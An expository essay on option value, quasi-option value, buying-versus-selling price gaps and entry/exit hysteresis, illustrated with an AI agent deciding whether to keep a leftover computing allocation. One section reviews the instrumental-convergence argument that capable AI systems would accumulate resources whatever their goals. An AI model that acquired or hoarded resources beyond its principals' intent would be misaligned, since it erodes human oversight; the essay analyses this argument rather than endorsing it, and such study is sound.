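# Option value and the asymmetry between acquiring and giving up resources under uncertainty

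## Options, costly reversal and the question of keeping what one gains

Option value is the extra worth of being able to decide after learning more instead of deciding now. Economists developed the idea for parks, forests and factories, where a choice can be hard to undo and more will be known later. A person, firm or machine that is unsure what it will need has a reason to keep what it has, but also a reason to delay acquiring what it lacks. Writers on AI safety have mostly focused on the reason to keep resources, because they have long argued that capable AI systems would gather resources whatever their goals. The reason to delay matters just as much to whether option value supports that argument.

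### A leftover computing allocation

Suppose an AI agent that runs data-analysis jobs for a company has just finished one and still holds a computing allocation, a reserved block of processor time. The agent estimates a one-half chance that a second job will come next week. If the job comes, the allocation will be worth 100 credits to the agent; otherwise it will be worth nothing. Anyone can buy or sell such an allocation for 50 credits, this week or next. The provider charges 20 credits to undo a trade, whether the customer is buying back what it sold or returning what it bought. Holding the allocation for the week costs 5 credits. The agent doesn't value processor time for its own sake and wants only to end up with as many credits' worth as it can.

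The expected value of a prospect is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Here the expected value of using the allocation is half of 100 plus half of nothing, or 50. That equals the market price, and holding the allocation costs 5 credits, so on a quick calculation selling is better.

But the agent will know next week whether the job is coming. If it keeps the allocation until then, it can use it if the job comes (worth 100) or sell it if not (for 50). The two outcomes are equally likely, so keeping is worth 75 on average, or 70 after the holding cost. If the agent sells today, it gets 50. If the job then comes, it can buy the allocation back for 70, including the fee, and gain 30. That happens half the time and adds 15 on average, so selling today is worth 65, which is 5 less than keeping.

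Suppose instead that the same agent starts with no allocation. If it buys today, it pays 50 plus 5 for the week, and next week it gets either 100 or a refund of 30, for an expected gain of 10. If it waits, it buys only when the job comes and gains 50 half the time, for an expected gain of 25, which is 15 more than buying today.

So an agent with the same beliefs, goal and price keeps the allocation if it has it and does not buy it if it lacks it. This is because of the fee: moving early in either direction carries a one-half chance of having to pay 20 credits to move back, an expected loss of 10. The holding cost reduces the advantage of keeping from 10 to 5 and raises the advantage of not buying from 10 to 15. If the week's holding cost were above 10, the agent would sell. Zhao and Kling (1998) built a general model of a buyer and a seller on this kind of reasoning in *Real Options and the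 WTP/WTA Disparity*. A hedging agent, like this one, is unsure what it will need, expects to learn more, and keeps courses of action open in the meantime.

### Costs that an agent can and cannot get back

The 5 credits are a carrying cost, the cost per period of keeping a resource. The 70 credits are the re-acquisition cost, the cost of getting the resource back after giving it up. The agent also has free disposal, the ability to drop a resource later at no cost, because it can always let the allocation lapse. Many resources lack free disposal, such as a lease with a minimum term.

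*Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust* (Pindyck, 2005) defines a sunk cost as spending that a firm has made and cannot recover even by going out of business. Selling the asset second-hand may not recover the money. The owner of a steel mill will want to sell when steel prices are low, which is when no other steel company will pay much for a mill. Used computers lose value because buyers cannot tell a good machine from a bad one, so they offer the price of an average one. A fixed cost, by contrast, lasts only as long as the activity does, and most carrying costs are of this sort. In a two-period example of Pindyck's, a firm will enter an uncertain market if the sunk cost is no more than about 16.7 per period, but it will accept a fixed cost of up to 22.2 per period because it can shut down and stop paying if demand collapses.

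Irreversibility comes in degrees. Following the economists Jones and Ostroy, Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, counts one position as more flexible than another if, for any given outlay, the decision-maker can reach a larger set of new positions from it. In the extreme case, a position is perfectly irreversible, and nothing the decision-maker does can change what follows. The trades in the running example are partly reversible, since reversing one costs 20 credits.

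In finance, a call option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a set price, and a put option is the same kind of right to sell. The agent without the allocation has something close to a call, because it can buy at 50 next week but doesn't have to. The agent with the allocation has something close to a put. In *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*, Abel, Dixit and colleagues find that the chance to expand later (a call) generally lowers a firm's incentive to invest today, while the chance to sell off later (a put) raises it.

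Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, treats any investment a firm can postpone as a call option. In his example, a factory costs $800 and will make one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for $100 today, and from next year on it will sell for either $150 or $50, with even odds. At Pindyck's discount rate of 10 per cent, $110 next year is worth $100 today. The factory's output is then worth $1,100, so building today brings an expected gain of $300, and by the rule business schools teach, the firm should build. Yet if the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, its expected gain is $386 in today's money. Waiting is worth $86 more even though the firm gives up a year of sales. If the factory cost less than $642, however, the lost sales would outweigh the benefit of knowing the price, and the firm should build at once.

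### What information is worth to an agent that can wait

Environmental economists had reached the same idea earlier while studying preservation. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered wild land that nobody could restore once it was developed. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Both criticized replacing an uncertain benefit with its expected value. A planner who does this will take irreversible steps too often, because the calculation leaves out the benefit of being able to choose again after learning more. Arrow and Fisher called this benefit quasi-option value.

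Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the two-period version. In terms of the running example, let K be what it will be worth next week to keep and use the allocation, let R be what it will be worth to release it, and let E stand for expected value. Then

quasi-option value = E[max(K, R)] − max(E[K], E[R]).

The first term is the agent's average payoff if it learns the facts and then takes the better action. The second is its average payoff if it commits today to whichever action has the better average. K is 100 or 0 with even odds and R is 50, so the first term is 75, the second is 50, and the quasi-option value is 25 credits. This value can never be negative, because an agent that learns first can still take the action with the better average every time, and it gains whenever it learns that the other action is better. Fisher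 derives this from Jensen's inequality, a theorem about averages of convex functions such as "take the larger". The value is zero if no possible news would change the choice. It is also zero if waiting brings no news and, as the OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out, there is then nothing to gain by delay.

Option value does not depend on risk aversion. A risk-averse agent prefers a sure 50 to an even chance of 100 or nothing. The agent in the example is indifferent between the two, but it still gains 25 from being able to choose late. Similarly, if the firm in Pindyck's factory example removed all price risk by selling its widgets in advance on a futures market, building today would still yield $300 and waiting would still be better.

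An older idea with nearly the same name does depend on attitudes to risk, but it plays no part in the hedging agent's calculation. Weisbrod (1964), in *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods*, imagined a private park that the owner would close because its revenue does not cover its costs. People who might visit one day, some of whom never will, would pay something to keep that option, but the owner has no way of charging them. Reiling and Anderson (1980), in *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, describe the debate that followed. Long called this option value "the unrecognized son of that old goat, consumer's surplus", meaning the ordinary benefit that buyers enjoy above the price they pay. Lindsay compared it to an insurance premium. Later research gave more support to the insurance interpretation. Graham-Tomasi reports that Weisbrod's value derives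 from risk aversion, and Fisher adds that it can be negative as well as positive.

Even within the newer tradition, the terms differ slightly in meaning. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that quasi-option value differs from the value of Pindyck's option to postpone. Fisher had argued that they were the same. Under Traeger's definitions, the quasi-option value in the widget factory example is $114, the amount that learning adds to the $273 a firm would expect if it had to wait a year without learning anything. Delay by itself costs $27, the drop from $300 to $273. Subtracting that cost from the quasi-option value gives Pindyck's $86 (the figures are rounded). A hedging agent should act on the net figure, because it may do better to act today even when it values information highly.

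Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, independently of the decision. But sometimes a firm can learn only by investing, as when it alone pursues a line of research and cannot know the cost until it spends money. Pindyck observes that this creates a reason to invest early. Similarly, an agent that could find out what processor time is good for only by buying some would have a reason to buy it.

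### More options at no cost

These results rest on a simpler one. If an agent's set of available plans grows, and every old plan remains available on the same terms, the best expected value the agent can attain does not fall. As Traeger remarks, an option is not an obligation, so the agent can still choose the plan it would have chosen before.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, carry this over to AI agents. Their model divides the world into regions. The agent cares about the final state of some regions and is indifferent to others, and the resources it holds determine which actions it can take. A "cheap lunch" is a course of action in one region that uses up nothing permanently and yields something new, such as building solar panels, which eventually return the energy used to make them. Their first theorem states that if a region the agent is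 indifferent to offers a cheap lunch that the agent can fit in alongside an optimal plan, then at least one optimal plan takes resources from that region. Another optimal plan may leave the region alone. A second theorem adds the condition that the resources make possible a better outcome elsewhere than the agent could reach without them. Every optimal plan then takes resources from the region.

The costless result shows only that keeping the leftover allocation is no worse than dropping it. If keeping it costs nothing and there is any chance of a use for it, keeping it is better. If there is no such chance, the agent is indifferent, and even the smallest carrying cost is enough to make it drop the allocation.

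"At no cost" also leaves out the purchase price, whatever else the agent could have done with the money, and carrying costs, which include the effort of keeping track of things. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. The phrase is also accurate only if disposal is free. An agent that must keep paying for an allocation it no longer wants cannot carry out the plan "have no allocation", so the new set of plans does not contain the old set.

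Keeping options open can also hurt an agent if other parties notice and respond. A company that sees its agent holding idle processors may cut the next allocation, and a partner may refuse a deal with an agent that has kept a way to back out. Bostrom notes a similar problem with information, since the standard proof that its value is never negative assumes, often wrongly, that agents are not transparent to one another. Finally, the agent has to find the best plan in the larger set. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that literal maximisation is intractable in any realistic environment, and an agent with limited time may choose worse from a long list than from a short one.

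### Resources as a means to almost any goal

The thesis of instrumental convergence is that certain means, including resources, serve a wide range of final goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These include acquiring resources and using them efficiently. Bostrom named the thesis and stated it more carefully. He argued that some instrumental aims raise the chance of success for many goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. In his example, even an agent that wanted only to make 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to recheck its count, provided that doing so had no relevant downside. He adds that agents that can't easily acquire or use resources may often find that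 getting more isn't worth the effort. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) likewise say that the instrumental value of resources depends on the system and the constraints under which it operates. These claims, like the later theorems on power-seeking, are about many possible goals, whereas the hedging agent has one goal and does not yet know what will serve it.

Bostrom's agent acquires resources, whereas the agent with the leftover allocation only declines to give up what it already has, and with the same beliefs would have declined to buy it. To connect the second behaviour to the first, we need to know when the price an agent would pay for a resource differs from the price it would accept to part with it, and when that difference makes its holdings grow rather than stay the same. It also matters whether such an agent is choosing consistently or making a mistake.

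## Why giving up a resource takes a higher price than acquiring it

Suppose today's price in the computing example changes, while next week's price stays at 50 credits. If the agent has no allocation, waiting is still worth 25 credits on average, and buying today at a price p is worth 60 − p, after accounting for the week's holding cost and the chance of a return fee. So it will buy at 35 credits or less. If it has an allocation, keeping it is still worth 70 credits and selling it today is worth p + 15, so it will sell at 55 or more. At any price between 35 and 55, the agent neither buys nor sells.

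The 35 credits are its willingness to pay (WTP), the highest price at which an agent would acquire a resource now instead of waiting. The 55 credits are its willingness to accept (WTA), the lowest price at which it would give the resource up now instead of waiting. *A new explanation for the WTP/WTA disparity* (Zhao and Kling, 2001) added "instead of waiting" to the textbook definitions, which leave time out. On the textbook view, the two prices should be close unless the sums are large enough to change how rich the trader feels. Surveys and laboratory experiments had nevertheless found sellers asking several times what buyers would pay. The paper proposed that at least part of the difference is the compensation people require for giving up the chance to learn more before trading.

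### The buyer's price and the seller's price

Their model has two periods and one unit of a good. The agent is risk-neutral, so it cares only about the expected total of its money and, if it owns the good, the good's value. That value, G, is unknown but lies between zero and a known maximum. In the second period, the agent will receive a free signal about G and update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Zhao and Kling give the example of a woman considering buying a painting, whose art dealer friend can look at it in two weeks.

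The agent can return what it bought at a cost r, or buy back what it sold at a cost b. It learns the true G as soon as it has traded, so it knows whether undoing the trade is worthwhile. The agent may also be impatient. It values a gain next period at β times the same gain today, where the discount factor β is between 0 and 1. The woman's β is low if she wants the painting for a party tomorrow and close to 1 if the party is next month.

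Let the price be p in both periods. An agent that buys now either keeps the good or returns it and loses only the fee, so its expected gain is

buy now: E[max(G − p, −r)].

An agent that waits sees the signal s and buys only if the purchase then looks worthwhile. Write V(p, s) for the same expected gain worked out with the revised beliefs. Waiting is then worth

wait: β × E[max(0, V(p, s))].

At a price of zero, the agent should buy now, because it would take the good whatever the signal and waiting would only delay the gain. At a price equal to the maximum possible value, buying now brings a loss that waiting avoids. The advantage of waiting rises steadily between these prices, and Zhao and Kling prove that buying now and waiting are equally valuable at exactly one price, which is the WTP.

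The seller's calculation has the same form. The expected gain from selling now, relative to keeping the good for ever, is E[max(p − G, −b)], because a seller who regrets the sale can buy the good back and lose only the fee b. The expected gain from waiting is β × E[max(0, W(p, s))], where W(p, s) is the gain from selling, calculated with the revised beliefs. Selling is better than waiting only if the price is high enough, and the WTA is the price at which the two gains are equal.

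Waiting protects buyers and sellers from trades they would regret. Committing today gives up that protection, so a buyer wants a discount and a seller wants a premium. Zhao and Kling (2000), in *Willingness-to-Pay, Compensating Variation, and the Cost of Commitment*, call these amounts commitment costs. In their account, the good has the same average value whether the agent is buying or selling, whereas under the better-known endowment effect, people value a thing more because they own it.

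### When no trade can be undone

If r and b are so high that nobody would ever pay them, as with the felling of an old forest, the model has an exact solution. Let M be the average value of G on today's beliefs. Let q be the probability of a signal bad enough to stop the agent from buying at the price in question, and L the average value of G after such a signal. Then

WTP = [(1 − β) × M + β × q × L] / [(1 − β) + β × q].

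The WTP is a weighted average of M and L. The more patient the agent, the more weight falls on L, the value after bad news. Good news does not appear separately at all, because an agent that would buy after good news loses nothing on that score by having bought already. For the seller, let k be the probability of a signal good enough to stop a sale and H the average value after such a signal:

WTA = [(1 − β) × M + β × k × H] / [(1 − β) + β × k].

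Here only good news matters, since a seller has nothing to regret if the good turns out to be worthless.

Suppose, for illustration, that G is 10 or 0 with equal chance, the agent learns which next period, β is 0.9, and trades can't be reversed. Buying now gives 5 − p. Waiting gives a one-half chance of gaining 10 − p, discounted by 0.9, which is 0.45(10 − p). The two are equal when p is about 0.91. Selling now gives p − 5, while waiting gives 0.45p, because half the time the agent will find that the good is worthless and sell it for p. Those are equal when p is about 9.09. So an agent that thinks the good is worth 5 on average will pay less than 1 for it today but won't sell it for less than 9.

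Both prices are 4.09 away from the average of 5, but only because the odds are even. If the chance of the good being worth 10 is instead one in five, its average value is 2, the WTP is about 0.24 and the WTA is about 7.14. The seller's premium of 5.14 is then almost three times the buyer's discount of 1.76. If the chance is four in five, the buyer's discount is almost three times the seller's premium. So when a resource will probably be useless but could be very valuable, an agent is much more reluctant to sell it than its average value would suggest, but only a little more reluctant to buy it.

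The result also depends on next period's price. In the model, a low price today will still be available next period, which makes waiting more attractive. If next period's price will be 5 regardless of today's offer, waiting is worth only 2.25 to a buyer or a seller, so with even odds an agent will buy today at 2.75 or less and sell today at 7.25 or more. Zhao and Kling explain this by comparing two ways to persuade a hesitant buyer. A shop that charges 5 could offer a one-day discount of 2.25, which is the quasi-option value at that price, or permanently cut the price by 4.09. The permanent cut has to be larger because it also benefits a customer who waits. *Welfare Measures when Agents can Learn* (Zhao and Kling 2009) later gave a general relation between the two measures, in which the commitment cost equals the quasi-option value after that value is annualised and expressed in money.

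### Five conditions for a gap

For commitment costs to arise, Zhao and Kling require that the agent

1. is uncertain what the good is worth to it,
2. expects to learn more,
3. has some willingness to wait,
4. expects reversing the trade to cost something, and
5. must decide now although it might prefer to delay.

They predict that the gap will shrink as any of these weakens. The table changes the illustration one feature at a time.

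| Change to the illustration | WTP | WTA | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 9.09 | 8.18 |
| The good is worth 6 or 4, not 10 or 0 | 4.18 | 5.82 | 1.64 |
| The signal is right only three times in four | 2.95 | 7.05 | 4.09 |
| β is 0.5, not 0.9 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 3.33 |
| Undoing a trade costs 0.7 | 3.00 | 7.00 | 4.00 |
| There will be no chance to trade later | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0 |

When trades are irreversible, the gap in this example is proportional to the spread of possible values, so cutting the spread to a fifth cuts the gap to a fifth. But uncertainty without learning is not enough to create a gap. *Value and Outcome Uncertainty as Explanations for the WTA vs WTP Disparity* (Neilson, McKee and Berrens, 2007) works out both prices for an agent that learns nothing before it trades and cannot delay the trade. In its model, the two prices are equal however uncertain the agent is, unless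 the agent distorts probabilities or is loss-averse, meaning that a loss matters more to it than an equal gain. By the paper's formula, an agent for which losses count ten times as much as gains would pay at most 0.91 for an even chance of 10 or 0 and would ask at least 9.09. These are the same prices as in the illustration, so the two prices alone do not show whether an agent is loss-averse or waiting for news.

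The value of waiting depends on how far the agent's estimate is likely to move. If a good is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0, a signal that is right three times in four moves the estimate to 7.5 or 2.5. These values are half as far apart as 10 and 0, so the gap between the agent's selling and buying prices is half what it would be if the signal were always right.

Patience has the largest effect. Zhao and Kling prove that greater patience lowers the WTP and raises the WTA, as does a more informative signal. At β = 1, where the agent loses nothing by waiting, the WTP in their model falls to the lowest value the good could have and the WTA rises to the highest, which are 0 and 10 in the illustration. This result assumes that for any price above zero, some possible signal would make it almost certain that the good is worth less. If the best signal available is right three times in four, the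 WTP falls only to 2.5 and the WTA rises only to 7.5, even for a perfectly patient agent. For Zhao and Kling's hungry tourists and desperate last-minute shoppers, β is close to zero and both prices are close to the average value.

Under the last condition, an agent pressed to answer now demands compensation only if it believes that it could otherwise have traded later. If today is the last chance, refusing preserves no option to buy or sell, and the final row of the table applies. Zhao and Kling argue that people in experiments do think they can trade later, since shops outside also sell coffee mugs and chocolate. The same reasoning explains why a shop gains from a "limited-time offer", which removes the customer's chance of getting the same price next week. In a survey on water quality, Corrigan, Kling and Zhao likewise found that people would pay significantly less now if they could put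 off their decision until more was known.

An agent that can choose when to trade may show little gap between its buying and selling prices in the trades it makes. It gathers information until learning more isn't worth the delay, and by then its commitment cost is small. Zhao and Kling therefore expect the gap to be small in competitive markets, though it may persist where there is always a little more to learn or where there is a deadline. They give the example of a graduate student who has one week to answer a job offer.

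### Rights to return and to buy back

A right to return a good raises what a buyer will pay now, and a right to buy it back lowers what a seller will ask. Both effects follow from Zhao and Kling's two propositions, that the WTP falls as returning the good gets more expensive and the WTA rises as buying it back gets more expensive. Firms use the first effect when they offer money-back guarantees and trial periods. The second is less familiar, but in *A Dynamic Explanation of the Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, Kling, List and Zhao (2010) guaranteed some sellers of sports cards that they could buy their goods back, and those sellers asked for less.

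In the illustration, suppose undoing a trade in either direction costs c. When c is above 0.91, the right to undo does not change either price, because a buyer that has paid 0.91 for something worthless will not spend more than that to get its money back. When c is below 0.91, the WTP is 10 − 10c and the WTA is 10c. If c is 0.7, the WTP is 3 and the WTA is 7. If c is 0.5, both are 5, so the gap closes even though undoing a trade still costs something.

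If the fee is lower still, the agent's buying price rises above its selling price. At a fee of 0.2, it will pay up to 8 for a good with an average value of 5 and sell the same good for as little as 2, because it can reverse either trade. The buyer that pays 8 has an even chance of gaining 2 or getting a refund and losing only the 0.2 fee, and it learns the good's value without waiting. The seller that accepts 2 has an even chance of keeping the 2 or paying 0.2 to get back a good worth 10. In both roles, the agent does better to trade at once and reverse the trade later if it proves to be a mistake.

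So the fourth condition is too weak. Reversal has to cost more than delay, and how much more depends on the agent's patience. At a price of 5, waiting costs the agent in the illustration a tenth of an expected gain of 2.5, or 0.25. Moving early costs it the fee half the time, so the two costs are equal at a fee of 0.5. If β were 0.99, they would be equal at a fee of 0.05, and for a perfectly patient agent any fee makes waiting better. A very patient agent can therefore show a wide gap even when undoing a trade is cheap.

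A low return fee can also make greater uncertainty raise the WTP instead of lowering it. Without a right of return, changing the possible values from 6 or 4 to 10 or 0 lowers the WTP from 4.18 to 0.91. With a return fee of 0.2, the same change raises it from 4.18 to 8, because the buyer can keep the resource if it is worth 10 and return it if it is worth 0. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) reports a similar result in a model of how companies adopt AI. Greater uncertainty about how good the technology will become, with the average unchanged, raises the value of delaying an irreversible deployment and the value of a pilot whose possible loss is limited, but it does not change the value of deploying immediately. Whether a firm in the model waits or runs a pilot depends on what the pilot costs and how much the firm learns from it.

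Kling and her co-authors go a step further and ask who has to pay the cost of reversal. They add an outside market in which the agent can buy or sell after it has learned more, and they allow a separate cost for each later trade. The two prices become

WTP = average value − (value of buying later − value of reselling),

WTA = average value + (value of selling later − value of buying back).

But buying back what one has sold is just buying later, and reselling what one has bought is just selling later. If buying later and selling later each cost the same whatever the agent did before, the bracket in the second line is the negative of the bracket in the first. The WTP and the WTA are then equal, though they need not equal the average value.

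In the computing example, the range from 35 to 55 credits exists because the provider's 20-credit fee falls only on undoing a trade. Suppose the fee applied to every trade next week, whether or not it reversed an earlier one. An agent that held an allocation at the end of today could then expect 60 credits, and one without an allocation could expect 15, regardless of how they got there. The allocation would be worth 45 credits today to both, and the range would disappear. If the provider also charged 20 credits on today's trades, the agent would pay at most 25 and ask at least 65, but that gap of 40 is just the two fees and would exist even if the agent knew everything.

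Cancellation charges and restocking fees fall only on those who change their minds, unlike many ordinary trading costs, such as a dealer's margin, which fall on anyone who trades. Costs of reversal like these make the option to wait worth more than the option to undo. Kling and colleagues suggest that a difference in beliefs can have the same effect in people, since the prospective buyers in their experiment expected resale to be harder than the owners did. A hedging agent with accurate beliefs would not have that reason for a gap between its buying and selling prices, so it would need an actual cost of reversing a trade.

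### Slow to buy as well as slow to sell

Where the gap exists, the prices between the WTP and the WTA form a range of inaction, in which an agent neither acquires the resource if it lacks it nor gives it up if it has it. For example, an agent that values a good at 5 on average might refuse to sell it for 9, but would also refuse to buy it for 1 if it didn't already have it, so its refusal to sell need not mean that it is hoarding.

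Suppose there are a hundred agents like the one in the illustration, fifty of whom own the good, and a dealer buys and sells it at 5 in both periods. No agent trades in the first period. In the second, the good proves valuable to about half of the owners and about half of the non-owners. About twenty-five owners sell and about twenty-five non-owners buy, so about fifty agents own the good, as at the start.

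With other odds the total does change, though not because of the gap. If the good has a one-in-five chance of being valuable, agents that ignored the option to wait would all sell at once, since the price of 5 is more than the average value of 2. Hedging agents wait a period before the number of owners falls from fifty to about twenty, so they keep the resources for longer. If the chance is four in five, agents that ignored the option would all buy at once, and a hundred would own the good in the first period. Hedging agents again wait, so only fifty own it in the first period and about eighty in the second, which makes total holdings smaller in both periods.

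By itself, the gap between an agent's low buying price and its high selling price makes the agent slower both to acquire resources and to give them up. The gap would increase the agent's holdings over time only if the agent received resources without buying them, such as through a windfall, and then kept them because its selling price was high.

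## Separate triggers for acquiring and giving up when uncertainty continues

The computing agent has to wait only once, because by next week it will know whether the second job is coming. The value of many other resources stays uncertain. Rents and copper prices keep changing for as long as anyone owns the building or the mine, so waiting never settles the uncertainty. *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) works out when a firm should acquire such a resource and when it should give it up. The firm acquires the resource when the price of the resource's output rises to an entry trigger, and gives it up when that price falls to a lower exit trigger. In the range of inaction between the two triggers, the firm stays as it is.

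### A firm that can enter, leave and return

In Dixit's model, a firm is either idle or active. While active, it produces one unit a year, sells it at the market price P and pays a running cost w. Becoming active costs k and leaving costs l. A firm that has left must pay k again to return. Being active corresponds to holding a resource, so w is the carrying cost, and k is both the cost of acquiring the resource and the re-acquisition cost. If l is zero, the firm has free disposal.

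The price follows a random walk, which here means that it moves up or down by random percentages and past movements do not help predict later ones. Volatility measures the size of these movements. At a volatility of 10 per cent, the price typically changes by about a tenth over a year. If there is no trend, the expected price on any future date is today's price.

If the firm treated that forecast as certain, it would enter once the price covered the running cost plus interest on the entry cost, w + ρk, where ρ is the interest rate. It would leave once the price fell below w − ρl. In Dixit's central case, w is 1, k is 4, l is 0 and the interest rate is 2.5 per cent, so the firm would enter above 1.10 and leave below 1. With a volatility of 10 per cent, however, it should enter at 1.4667, which is 33 per cent above the full cost of 1.10, and leave at 0.7657, which is 23 per cent below the running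 cost. Uncertainty therefore makes the range of inaction seven times as wide.

### Two states that are options on each other

An idle firm has an option to enter. When it uses that option, it gets the income from production and also an option to leave. When it leaves, it gets the option to enter back. Dixit therefore treats the idle firm and the active firm as call options on each other and solves for their values together. Without a trend, they are

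idle firm: V₀(P) = B × P^m

active firm: V₁(P) = (P − w)/ρ + A × P^(−n).

The idle firm earns nothing, so its whole value is the option to enter, which rises with the price. For the active firm, (P − w)/ρ is the value of producing forever, and the last term is the value of the option to leave, which is higher when the price is low. The exponents m and −n are the two solutions for x of ½σ²x(x − 1) = ρ, where σ is the volatility. In the central case m is 2.79 and n is 1.79. Dixit needs four conditions to find the remaining unknowns, which are A, B and the two triggers.

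Two of these are value-matching conditions, under which the firm neither gains nor loses when it switches. At the entry trigger, an idle firm is worth as much as an active firm minus the entry cost. At the exit trigger, an active firm is worth as much as an idle firm minus the exit cost.

The other two are smooth-pasting conditions, which require the values on either side of each switch to also change at the same rate as the price moves. If the value of entering rose faster with the price than the value of staying idle at the entry trigger, the firm could do better by waiting a moment, then entering if the price rose and staying out if it fell. Over a short enough wait, the gain from choosing after the price moves exceeds the income lost. If the value of entering rose more slowly, the firm should already have entered at a lower price.

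In the central case, A is 7.68 and B is 6.36. At the entry trigger, producing forever is worth 18.67 and the option to leave is worth 3.87, for a total of 22.54. Subtracting the entry cost of 4 leaves 18.54, which equals the value of the idle firm at that price.

The whole solution is easier to see in the difference between the two values,

G(P) = V₁(P) − V₀(P),

which is the advantage of being active at price P. The firm enters when G reaches k and leaves when G falls to −l. By smooth pasting, the curve of G is flat at both points. Above the entry trigger G stays at k, because a firm without the resource would acquire it at once, and below the exit trigger it stays at −l, because a firm with the resource would drop it at once.

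G is the same for a firm that has the resource and one that lacks it. If someone made a special offer today, an idle firm would pay up to G to become active, and an active firm would accept anything above G to become idle, so WTP equals WTA. Kling and her co-authors found the two prices equal in this case, since entering later costs k whatever the firm did before. The range of inaction comes from the terms on which the firm can actually trade. In the central case, acquiring the resource costs 4 and giving it up brings in nothing, and between the triggers G lies between 0 and 4.

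### Staying at a loss when leaving is free

At a price of 1.2, producing forever is worth 8. Entry costs 4, so by the ordinary rule the firm would gain 4 by entering. But entering also uses up an option worth 10.59 and provides an option to leave worth only 5.54. G is therefore just under 3, which is less than the entry cost, so the firm should not enter.

The exit trigger is more surprising because leaving costs nothing in the central case, yet the firm carries on until it is losing 0.23 a year, almost a quarter of its running cost. At a price of 0.9 it loses 0.1 a year and would close if it expected that price to last. It stays open because a firm that leaves must pay 4 to return if the price recovers, which makes an active firm worth 5.28 at that price, about 0.5 more than an idle one. If entry were also free, the firm could leave and return at will, and both triggers would equal the running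 cost. Bertolosi, Fusai and Kyriakou (2025), in *Alternative Price Dynamics and Valuation of Flexible Strategies*, note this limit for a firm that can suspend and restart production at no cost.

In *Investment and Hysteresis*, Dixit (1992) proposed that this is why firms tolerate operating losses for long periods and do not invest as soon as the price exceeds long-run average cost. He concluded that a great deal of inertia is optimal under uncertainty.

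The firm should bear losses only up to a point. If k were so high that a firm could never return, an active firm in the central case would stay until the price fell to 0.64, or 36 per cent below its running cost. Below that price, the losses from waiting would outweigh the chance of a recovery.

### How small a cost is enough

The table gives the solution of Dixit's equations when one feature of the central case changes at a time.

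| Case | Full cost, w + ρk | Entry trigger | Exit trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central case | 1.10 | 1.47 | 0.77 |
| Entry cost of 0.4, not 4 | 1.01 | 1.17 | 0.87 |
| Volatility of 2.5%, not 10% | 1.10 | 1.21 | 0.91 |
| No return after leaving | n/a | n/a | 0.64 |

Cutting the entry cost by 90 per cent still leaves the range of inaction more than two-fifths as wide as before. Under the ordinary rule, a firm with an entry cost of 0.4 would enter at 1 per cent above its running cost, but it should wait until almost 17 per cent above. Cutting volatility by three-quarters narrows the range about as much.

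Sødal (2001), in *Entry, Exit and Scrapping Decisions with Investment Lags*, derived the same model by working out what a firm could expect to earn from any pair of triggers and then looking for the best pair. In one of his examples, entering and leaving each cost a twentieth of a year's running cost, and volatility is only 5 per cent. The triggers are still about 6 per cent above and below the running cost, whereas the ordinary rule would put them 0.25 per cent away.

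Dixit (1991), in *Analytical Approximations in Models of Hysteresis*, used approximate solutions to explain why such slight irreversibility matters. G has to rise by the switching cost, k + l, between the triggers and be flat at each end. When the range between the triggers is narrow, the slope of G in the middle is proportional to the square of the width, so the total rise is proportional to the cube. The width is therefore proportional to the cube root of the switching cost, so making the cost a thousand times smaller makes the range only about ten times narrower.

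Sødal's method also gives the cost of choosing the wrong triggers. When volatility is low and switching is expensive, a firm loses little by setting its exit trigger too low, because it will seldom need to leave, but it loses much more by getting its entry trigger wrong. A firm that was too reluctant to give things up would therefore see little sign of the mistake in its profits.

### The same price and different holdings

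Suppose two firms have the same costs and forecasts as in the central case, but only one has a plant. At a price of 1, G is 1.32. The firm with the plant keeps it because leaving would lose 1.32, while the other firm does not enter because it would pay 4 to gain 1.32.

The two firms differ only in their histories. The older firm may have entered when the price rose to 1.5, before it fell back to 1, while the younger firm started up after the fall. The high price still affects the older firm, which Dixit calls hysteresis, an effect that remains after its cause has been reversed. The older firm would behave the same way if it had received the plant as a gift, because its decision depends on the current price and the cost of returning.

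The difference between the two firms lasts until the price reaches one of the triggers. If it reaches 1.4667 first, the younger firm enters, and if it reaches 0.7657 first, the older firm leaves. In the central case, a price that starts at 1 takes about ten years on average to reach a trigger. It is twice as likely to reach the exit trigger first, so the difference usually ends with neither firm having a plant.

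### Resources that rust and resources that keep

Dixit's firm has to pay k in full when it returns because it loses its capital as soon as it stops producing. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* describes such capital as rusting immediately upon disuse, and contrasts it with assets that an owner can mothball, or store for later use. When a ship stops sailing, its trained crew resembles the first kind of asset more than the ship does if the crew members find other jobs.

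Storage separates the decision to use a resource from the decision to own it. Sødal models a plant that costs 10 to build and 1 to start up each time, with production costs of 1 a year and storage costs of 0.1 a year. Stopping production and scrapping the plant are free, the interest rate is 5 per cent and the volatility is 20 per cent. The firm builds when the price rises to 2.66. It stops producing and stores the plant when the price falls to 0.68, restarts if the price recovers to 1.30, and scraps the plant if the price falls to 0.51. The prices for stopping and restarting do not depend on the cost of building, because a firm that has stored its plant does not need another one.

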